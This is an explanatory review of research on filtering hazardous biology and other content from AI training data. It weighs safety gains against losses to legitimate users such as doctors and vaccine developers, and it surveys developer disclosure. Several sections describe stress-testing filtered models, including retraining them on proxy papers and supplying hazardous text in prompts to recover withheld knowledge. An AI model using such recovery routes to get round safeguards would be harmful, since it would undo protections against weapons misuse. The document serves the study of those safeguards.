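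- **Multiple choice without the easy guesses.** They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868.
- **Hidden options.** The model sees only the question. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. Some questions don't work this way, such as those with the option "both A and D", and 1,076 remained.

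Dropping the 405 questions was necessary because the two main filtered models still scored 49 and 57 percent on them. Anyone who looked only at the full test would have overestimated how much hazardous knowledge had survived.

### The results

Scores are in percent. "Blocklist" means the blocklist alone, and "two-stage" means the blocklist followed by the classifier. The general average covers four tests: MMLU (57 school, university and professional subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The last row comes from the page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. That page lists scores for the whole family of models.

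| Filter on main corpus | Filter on final-stage data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, hidden options | WMDP-Bio average | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
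| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | Two-stage, threshold 0.5 | 38.0 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 44.1 | 55.8 |

The unfiltered model scored 14.7 points above random guessing on the WMDP-Bio average. The strictest filter, which applied the blocklist at both stages, removed 9.8 of those points, or 67 percent. The mixed filter in the third row removed 63 percent. A score on the test's 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The differences among the first four filters are small enough to be due to chance.

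The filter with a threshold of 0.5, which removed far less text, still achieved about three-fifths of the strictest filter's reduction.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filters as reducing WMDP-Bio scores to nearly chance, which is accurate for the version with hidden options. On multiple choice, the filtered models stayed 9 to 13 points above chance, either because some shortcuts remained or because the models had enough knowledge to rule out a wrong answer or two.

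The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice biology questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so the filtered model did worse because it knew less.

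### How good is the evidence for "no degradation"?

The filters evidently did no great damage to general ability, but there is no good evidence that they improved it. The mixed filter's general average is 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model's, with almost all of the gain coming from LAMBADA, where the mixed-filter model scored 54.1 percent and the unfiltered model 47.1 percent. LAMBADA scores were erratic in these models. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model scored 63.0 percent before the final stage of training and 47.1 percent after it. Without LAMBADA, the general average is 59.0 for the unfiltered model, 58.3 for the strictest filter and 59.2 for the mixed one.

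The model trained with the strictest filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge as a slight regression. Filtering may have caused the drop, or it may be chance variation between training runs, since the table has only one model for each filter. EleutherAI's scores from before the final stage of training suggest that chance matters at this scale. The blocklist model then scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, the unfiltered model 42.8 and the two-stage model 41.0. The two-stage filter removes only some of the documents that the blocklist removes, so if lost text explained these differences, the two-stage model should have scored between the other two. Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

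O'Brien and colleagues measured benign biology knowledge with the high school and college biology questions from MMLU. They chart this score separately and describe the filters' effects on general abilities as minor. MMLU has only about 450 of these questions, so a gap of around five points between two models could be chance.

The benign-biology test leaves out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. This is reasonable for testing whether *unrelated* knowledge survived, but it means the test provides little evidence about the legitimate knowledge most at risk. Medical students have to learn virology, and a filter against knowledge of dangerous viruses is more likely to damage knowledge of virology than of cell division or photosynthesis.

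For the mixed filter, the researchers also replaced the documents removed from the final-stage data with others that contained blocklisted terms but that the classifier had judged harmless. The model was therefore trained on extra biology in place of the biology it lost. A developer could sensibly do the same, but the result then reflects both the filtering and the replacement. The strictest filter removed every document with two listed terms, so the researchers could not use these replacements with it, and the resulting model scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the mixed-filter model.

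Finally, the unfiltered model had little specialised knowledge to lose. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, and the unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent. OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which are of similar size, scored 67.3 and 72.4 percent. Filtering can't make a model much worse at explaining why a lung transplant fails if the model can't explain it even when trained on unfiltered data.

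### How an average hides a narrow loss

Suppose a filter destroys a model's knowledge of virology, so that its score on that subject falls from 45 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects. If each subject counts equally, the MMLU score falls by

20 / 57 ≈ 0.35 points,

and the average of the four general tests falls by about 0.09 points. Nobody would notice either change among differences of one or two points between training runs. Yet the model would have become useless to someone studying virology.

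A fall of 1.7 points on MMLU could mean that the model lost 1.7 points in every subject, or that it lost 20 points in five subjects and nothing in the other 52. These are very different outcomes for a hospital, but the average fall is about the same in both.

MMLU has no separate subject for some legitimate knowledge. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed documents on transplant rejection and hepatitis B, and a general test may contain only a question or two on either. A better test would ask both models enough questions on infectious disease, immunology and gene therapy to detect a loss of a few points in each. Splitting the WMDP-Bio results by topic would also help, because losing knowledge of viral vectors mostly harms medicine and is further from the filter's purpose than losing knowledge of bioterrorism.

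### Further training and supplied text

A hospital or university might try to teach a filtered model the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this as an attack, training filtered models on WMDP's proxy papers for 300 million tokens. The models improved but still performed noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

The slow recovery of filtered knowledge is good for safety but also hinders legitimate users. The papers include research on viral vectors, so a gene therapy laboratory trying to restore the model's knowledge of its field would progress as slowly as an attacker. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, so ordinary adaptation to another task won't bring it back by accident.

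Supplying the information in the prompt works much better. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the prompt. The filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and use a biology text mostly intact.

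A doctor whose chatbot can search the medical literature may therefore lose less than the WMDP-Bio scores suggest. But the test simulated a perfect search, since every prompt contained the relevant abstract. A model that has never learned about a rare complication may not search for it. Even with the abstract, the filtered models remained slightly behind, perhaps because a good answer also draws on background knowledge.

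The same ability weakens the filter as a safeguard, because a search tool can also supply hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the search tool could read that text without the model, so the model may add little. How much it adds depends on how much help the person needs to understand the text.

### Anthropic's smaller reduction

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. With their chosen filter, accuracy on weapons-related WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure.

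They call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 percent.

Without subtracting the chance score, the reduction would be 9 percent. Subtracting it makes sense because a model that knows nothing still scores 25 percent, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors when the original score is low. Within the two scores' margins of error, the reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent.

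The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. It scored 33.7 percent, well below the 46 percent that can be scored on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much knowledge a filter would remove from a model that knows the subject well.

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 67 percent. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions, but the filters' different targets could explain a gap. O'Brien and colleagues aimed their filter at the fairly harmless topics that WMDP-Bio covers, while Chen and colleagues aimed theirs at harmful information about weapons. A precise filter against weapons knowledge should leave a model able to answer many of WMDP's questions. The smaller reduction may mean that Chen and colleagues' filter missed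 hazardous text, or that it kept more dual-use text.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions at the chosen threshold. Chemistry and biology scores were lower at more aggressive thresholds, as one would expect if there is no sharp boundary between hazardous knowledge and ordinary science. They did not report separate scores for medicine or virology, so their averages could also hide narrow losses.

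Mathematics scores went up at some filtering thresholds and down at others. A filter against weapons knowledge should barely affect mathematics, so these swings were probably noise. Small changes in the chemistry and biology scores may be partly noise too.

### OpenAI's negative result

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result from OpenAI. The company had filtered hazardous CBRN content from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see what effect the halving had, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been halved. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

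This result can be reconciled with the others because the experiments differ in how thoroughly they removed a subject. If a fact occurs in 100 documents and a developer discards half of them at random, about 50 copies remain, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed nearly every document that used the relevant vocabulary, so it isn't surprising that it had a larger effect.

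The comparison was also uncontrolled, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products and any other difference in their training could have masked the effect of the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues, citing gpt-oss as an example, write that none of the companies that report filtering describes its methods, says how much data it removed or gives a precise measure of how the filtering affected the model.

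If halving the biology data left the biology scores unchanged, biologists lost little from it. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, which would make sense if the model wasn't missing much biology to begin with. A light filter may therefore do little to hinder either biologists or attackers.

### Protein and genome models trained without viruses

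Some models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters. Evo 2, a genome model, had no training data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

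Filters on protein sequence data should make few wrong removals, because public databases record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can remove viral proteins without having to guess what a document is about, as text filters must. But nearly everything the filter removes is dual-use, because the same sequences matter to people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what virus research loses. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full protein database and others on versions without viral proteins. In one test, the models had to predict the effects of mutations by ranking thousands of mutant proteins by how well they work. The models were scored by the rank correlation between their predictions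 and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

Mutation predictions can help a vaccine developer anticipate how a virus will change, but they might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. The table shows how much the correlation changed in the largest model when the researchers removed all viral proteins.

| Virus family | Includes | Laboratory datasets | Change in correlation |
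|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | Dengue and Zika viruses | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae | Influenza viruses | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae | Viruses of bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral datasets | | 31 | −0.124 |

The average of −0.124 describes none of these families well, because an HIV researcher loses a great deal and an influenza researcher almost nothing. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only for Retroviridae, since the dengue and Zika figure rests on three datasets and could be due to chance.

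A developer worried about pandemics would not choose this pattern, because influenza is a leading pandemic threat and the filter barely affected the model's performance on it in this test. Performance on retroviruses probably fell so much because the unfiltered model predicted that family best, so its performance there had the furthest to fall. Language-modelling loss showed a similar mismatch, with most of the increase on viruses that infect humans but are not among the pathogens of greatest concern.

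Filtering did little harm to the models' performance on non-viral proteins. The filtered and unfiltered models predicted hidden amino acids in these proteins about equally well. In a test of which parts of a protein touch each other when it folds, the largest filtered model did 2.8 points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on the rest.

Developers can also choose how widely to filter. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11 percent of the database, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8 percent. The wider filter removed 42 times as many entries, but in a model with 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. A developer could therefore keep the viruses that infect bacteria,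 which are of interest as alternatives to antibiotics, while withholding those that infect people.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which predicts viral proteins fairly poorly even without a filter. Their tests measure how well the models predict, and nobody yet knows how to tell from that how dangerous a model is.

Excluding the sequences is an incomplete safeguard. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson found that Evo 2 retained some of the knowledge its developers had tried to exclude. Further training also restored most of what Maiwald and colleagues' models had lost. But Wei and colleagues add that Evo 2's predictions about viruses are still too unreliable for easy misuse. The same unreliability makes the predictions of little use to vaccine developers.

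### Do larger models lose more?

In the protein experiments, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, it rose by almost the same amount in both cases (0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it).

Language models seem to behave similarly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues also cite Ethan Roland and colleagues (2026), who found the same trend in experiments on language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

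If the trend continues, experiments on small models understate how much knowledge a filter withholds from both attackers and virologists, because a larger unfiltered model would have learned more. The gpt-oss result doesn't contradict this, even though that model is far larger than the others, because OpenAI only thinned out its biology data. The trend could still break at some size, since a very capable model might work out missing facts from the science it did learn. A controlled comparison of large models with and without the filter would show whether this happens.

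## Can a filter keep more legitimate text at the same level of safety?

Often it can, because many of the losses come from crude methods. Checking flagged pages more carefully reduces wrong removals, removing a passage instead of a page saves the harmless parts, and compensating for what the filter took out helps with the underrepresentation of groups. These remedies do much less for dual-use text.

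### A second stage and a higher threshold

The simplest improvement is to have a classifier check the documents that a blocklist flags, as O'Brien and colleagues did. When they used both filters throughout training, the model scored about the same on hazardous knowledge as with the blocklist alone, although the combination removed little more than half as many documents from the data for the final stage of training. Nearly half of the blocklist's removals from that data therefore seem to have added no measurable safety.

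Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 keeps far more text but makes the model somewhat less safe. At 0.5, the filter removed 5.7 million documents over the whole of pretraining, compared with 42.8 million for the blocklist, and achieved about three-fifths of the blocklist's reduction in hazardous knowledge. Achieving the other two-fifths required removing another 37 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried only these two thresholds, so one in between might keep most of the text and most of the safety.

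Checking the flagged documents takes little compute. It used less than a third of the filter's total, while about half was used to write artificial training examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. A developer could therefore add a third stage, in which a larger model rereads whatever the classifier would remove. But each extra stage can also let hazardous documents back in, as Chen and colleagues' second check may have done.

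### Removing words instead of pages

Even a careful second stage keeps or removes whole documents. A filter that works on single tokens could cut only the hazardous passage from a hospital's page on botulism. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is the main test of this idea. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazard because their models were too small to learn much about weapons. They aimed to remove the models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology, the closest neighbouring subject.

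Rathi and Radford first needed labels for individual tokens, which they got using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to one recognisable subject, such as drug research. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, had one language model describe each feature in words, and had another pick out the 600 medical ones.

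They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running the large model and its autoencoder over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier to predict the labels. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 on web text was 0.89, while the comparison document classifier reached 0.94 at its own task, so any advantage of token filtering doesn't come from a more accurate classifier.

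They tried two ways of using the labels:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical words in the text, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. The words still provide context for the rest of the sentence.
- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This withholds more, but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, which removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both methods raised the loss on medical text equally, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text. This is the most direct evidence that a filter can keep more legitimate knowledge at the same level of suppression.

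### What does the 7,000-fold figure mean?

For their best-known result, Rathi and Radford took filtered models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, and the model trained with token removal did only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth.

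In this series, training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the two fractions correspond to unfiltered models of about 330 million and 22 million parameters. The smallest model trained had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend below that size. The figure suggests a very large effect, but it isn't precise.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 also doesn't show how much more legitimate text is kept by filtering tokens, because the two filters removed different amounts of medicine. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but about 77 percent contained at least some medical tokens. Token filtering therefore removed medical passages from many documents that document filtering kept. This higher recall probably explains much of the gap.

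A later experiment by Glarou and Jaggi was less favourable to token filtering. They compared it with document filtering in models of about a billion parameters, removing 20 percent of tokens with each method, and measured loss on the correct answers to test questions. Relative to an unfiltered model, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase on biology was about a third of the increase on medicine. This doesn't contradict the 521-million-parameter result, because a document filter strict enough to match token filtering on medicine might have harmed biology more than token filtering did. But it suggests that switching from document to token filtering without loosening the threshold may remove more neighbouring knowledge.

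Nobody has yet published a token-level filter against weapons knowledge. Text about weapons is much rarer than text about medicine, so the filter's precision would be lower, but each mistake would remove a few words instead of a page.

### What if the target is wrong?

Rathi and Radford used medicine only as a stand-in, but their choice shows what happens when a filter's target includes knowledge that people need. Their definition, based mostly on the topics in medical exams, covered symptoms, treatments, virology and immunology, but not public health, psychiatry, pregnancy or childcare. Weapons filters have wrongly removed some of the same material, including papers on virology and immunology.

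The researchers then asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions. The unfiltered model correctly answered that adults get botulism from food contaminated with a toxin-producing bacterium. The document-filtered model attributed botulism to *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and advised against raw meat. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another language model judged the answers, and by its ratings token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 to 20.

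The document-filtered model's answer may be the most dangerous of the three, because it is wrong but sounds like ordinary food-safety advice. A developer can reduce this danger by training the filtered model to refuse medical questions, although the person asking then gets no answer. After such training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests.

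It may also be hard to make the refusals selective. In a test on the smallest models, those trained with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore have trouble teaching a filtered model to discuss strokes but refuse questions about pathogens.

### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Accuracy matters most when a classifier is already good. Rathi and Radford tested this by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Their classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its decisions would raise that to

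1 − (0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1) ≈ 19 percent.

Small increases in these errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less and less effect. Real errors are also less random than these. A classifier that regularly mistakes one kind of writing for the target could remove most of that writing, even if its overall error rate is low.

A developer with a poor classifier can still suppress a model's knowledge of a subject by setting a very low threshold for removing text and training a larger model. The filter then removes nearly all of the target text along with a lot of harmless text, and the larger model learns the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this works, although the strictest filters made models worse at everything.

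This approach relies on repetition in the corpus, so it is least suited to subjects that few pages explain, such as a rare immune disorder.

Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, rather than on token labels from an autoencoder, and these classifiers were only slightly worse as filters. This method is useful for subjects where nobody has found suitable autoencoder features.

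### Replacing what the filter removed

A developer can compensate for the text a filter removes rather than make the filter more precise. For one model, O'Brien and colleagues replaced removed documents with others that had been flagged but that the classifier had cleared, to keep the proportion of scientific text roughly constant.

These replacements are well chosen because they share vocabulary with the removed documents and may cover neighbouring subjects, but there are too few to replace every removed document. In the final-stage data, the classifier cleared about 3.9 million flagged documents and removed 4.4 million, so the rest of the replacements would have to be repeated documents or text from elsewhere.

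Replacing filtered documents with other text can preserve a model's general grasp of biology, but it can't restore a particular fact. For example, if a filter removes an article on why a lung transplant fails, another article on cell division won't supply that explanation.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues tried to keep the information in unsafe pages by having an 8-billion-parameter language model rewrite them. They read examples from across the range of safety scores, then wrote instructions for 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The model had to explain why the material was sensitive and make each sentence safe to read by itself. This produced a dataset of about 100 billion tokens. In their safety tests, adding rewritten text worked better than deletion alone.

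How much information survives the rewriting is less certain. One example from Maini and colleagues is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original gives the place and year, mentions that the victims were Black, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The excerpt they print leaves out all four facts and says that the people were hanging from trees, which the original does not.

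Rewriting also changes the author's voice. If a toxicity filter flags a gay man's essay for its reclaimed slurs, a rewritten version may keep his argument but lose the way he expressed it. For text in African American English, the loss could be nearly complete, because the dialect is what a model would have learned from it.

The method takes a fair amount of compute. By the usual estimates, generating a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about 6. Generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations, compared with about 10 billion to train Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. If the model being trained were much larger, generating the text would add relatively little compute.

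Rewriting works better for offensive text than for weapons knowledge. A lesson can describe racist propaganda without being racist, but a rewritten laboratory protocol is still hazardous if it keeps the hazardous steps. Leaving those steps out loses the same information as filtering the page.

### Reweighting what remains

When a filter makes a group scarcer in the training data, a developer can give the remaining examples more weight. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this in 2022 for an image generator. OpenAI's filter against sexual and violent images had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered images produced almost only men, while one trained on the unfiltered images produced more men than women.

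To undo the imbalance between these two words alone, each remaining image of a woman would need to count 0.94 / 0.86, or about 1.09, times as much as an image of a man. OpenAI wanted to correct many such imbalances without listing them. It therefore trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining image the weight

weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered).

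If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a powerful one might just have learned to reproduce the filter. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

Reweighting restores a group's share of the data but not the variety of what the filter removed. If the filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding, reweighting cannot bring any back. OpenAI wrote that the filter had removed about 5 percent of the dataset and that most of those images broke none of its rules.

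OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women, though the card gives no figures for either effect. Early versions of DALL·E 3 still sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, in response to innocent requests, and OpenAI used further safeguards on the output to reduce this.

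In principle, the same method could restore a dialect's share of a text corpus. By Deas and colleagues' counts, pages labelled as African American English would need a weight of about 1.5 to regain the share of C4 they had before word-list filtering. But most of those labels were wrong, so unless someone improved them first, the weighting would also increase the share of keyword lists and marketing posts.

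### Confining the hazard to a removable part of the model

Another approach is to train on the hazardous text but control where in the network the knowledge ends up. An early version, *Gradient Routing* (2024), assigned 20 tokens related to virology to a small part of a 700-million-parameter model. After the researchers deleted that part, loss rose by 0.182 on papers about hazardous biology and by 0.032 on ordinary educational web text. Loss on the papers still rose when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted part had held knowledge of more than those tokens.

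Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the method further. It has four steps:

1. When a document has a "hazardous" label, training changes only a reserved part of the network.
2. When a document has a "harmless" label, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest learns to work without it.
3. All other documents train the whole network as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

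The method still works when some of the text it targets is unlabelled. Once the reserved part of the model has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change that part too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. A developer who can tolerate missing some hazardous documents has less reason to set a very low threshold for flagging them, and so can avoid wrongly removing many harmless ones.

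In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model did worse on biology than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the broadly filtered model but worse than the narrowly filtered one. Matching an unfiltered model on general subjects took about 5 percent more compute with their method.

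The method doesn't preserve what a model could learn from a harmless document mislabelled as hazardous, because only the reserved part of the model learns from that document, and the developer then deletes that part. Legitimate knowledge closely related to the hazard could also spread into the reserved part and be deleted with it. Shilov and colleagues tested small models and measured only loss, so it remains to be shown that the method preserves useful medical answers in a large model.

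### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi used removed documents in the opposite way. Their method, DETER, first filters the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In a model of about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the filter from 100,000 to 2.09 million tokens.

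DETER mainly adds safety and does not save text. It could help legitimate users only if a developer relied on it to justify a narrower filter, and there is little evidence to support doing that. The one comparison that tested suppression without filtering used a small model, and suppression worked less well alone than with a filter.

Suppression also worsens performance on neighbouring subjects. At a billion parameters, it raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Misclassification can also do more harm, because DETER may train the model to predict a wrongly flagged article on kidney disease badly, while an ordinary filter only leaves it out of the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi point out this problem but did not test how much it matters. Even the stronger protection is modest in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the tokens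 used in pretraining.

### Giving vetted users the missing knowledge

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withhold knowledge from the public and still provide it to selected users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use documents in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. This could work quite well, because their filtered models answered questions nearly as accurately as the unfiltered one when the right text was in the prompt.

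This remedy conflicts with another safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried, "circuit breaking", which is further training that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous material. Models trained this way did badly on biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. A company that used circuit breaking on its public model would probably need a separate version for its vetted users.

A developer could also build the knowledge into a second model. Rathi and Radford propose training the public version on filtered text and then teaching a copy the dual-use material. They expect this to take much less compute than training a model from scratch. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it. Their method avoids this problem because a single training run produces a full version before the deletion and a restricted one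 after it.

None of this works for a fully open-weight release. Anyone who downloads a model can attach their own database to it, and nobody can restrict the full version once it is public. The people who vet users also make mistakes. A university virologist can probably prove who they are and why they need access, but a student or a doctor at a small rural clinic may find it harder.

### Why precision doesn't solve the dual-use problem

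A paper may contain a dual-use paragraph, such as one that lists the mutations that let an influenza virus escape antibodies. If the filter targets such knowledge, a second stage will only confirm that the paragraph should be removed. A token filter will remove the list but keep the paper's introduction. Replacement and reweighting will give the model other text about influenza, and rewriting will either keep the mutations or drop them. Only controlled access can give the list to vaccine developers and withhold it from most other people.

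More accurate filters can increase this kind of loss. If a crude filter misses half the papers on immune evasion, the model still learns something about the subject, which it wouldn't with a perfect filter. For a doctor, the 7,000-fold effect of token filtering on medicine is a larger loss than the 30-fold effect of document filtering.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier removes text about a subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove only text that makes a model more capable of harm. Methods that trace a model's abilities back to individual training examples might come closer. A filter using them would keep pages that mention a pathogen but teach nothing dangerous. It would still remove the list of mutations, because the same knowledge can be used to develop a vaccine or to cause harm. Without controlled access, the list can be kept for the vaccine developer only by choosing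 a narrower target for the filter, which makes the list available to everyone else too.

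## What would outsiders need in order to count wrong removals?

A developer decides what a filter targets and how strict it is, and outsiders usually can't check how many harmless documents it removed. To count those documents, outsiders would need the removed documents, or a random sample of them, and the size of the corpus before and after filtering. Few developers publish any of this.

### Eight strategies in 55 reports

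Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports is the broadest check on what developers disclose. They took most of the reports from public leaderboards, searched each one for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted what they found into eight strategies. Some early developers trained on sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia, while others started from chosen pages, such as those that Reddit users had linked to. Four more strategies are quality filters, toxicity classifiers, word lists and blacklists of web addresses. Another is to involve people directly. The team behind BLOOM, a multilingual model, held hackathons to choose websites. The eighth is to refer to the developer's own safety policy. Google, for example, wrote of its first Gemini models that it would "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies".

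The survey lists no strategy for another ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. That count is at least one too high. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of the same name, says OpenAI did report using word lists and classifiers to remove erotic content and other text from GPT-4's data. The Dolma team pieced together OpenAI's disclosures about the data from the main text, two appendices, four footnotes and a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model), so another reader could easily have missed this one.

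Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that descriptions had become vaguer. After criticism of web corpora in 2021, several developers released enough code or data for others to check their filters, but most later developers did not. The safety section of Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. It lists policies against hate speech, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the consensus, among other things, but doesn't specify which the filter enforced.

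### What the open projects released

C4 is still the easiest corpus to audit because two versions of it are public. The Dolma team released its corpus and the code for its filters, and tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Arnett and colleagues released their classifier and the two million labelled passages behind it. They point out that many other developers used proprietary classifiers, whose results outsiders can't reproduce.

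O'Brien and colleagues run the most open project on weapons filters. They published filtered and unfiltered models and the share of documents that most versions of the filter removed, but withheld the documents. Outsiders can therefore measure what the models lost, but not the filter's precision.

### What companies disclose about current models

Companies disclose much less. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that the company used its "Moderation API and safety classifiers" to filter out hateful content, violence, CBRN information and child sexual abuse material. Outsiders can run documents through the Moderation API, but without the other classifiers and the thresholds they can't tell which documents OpenAI removed.

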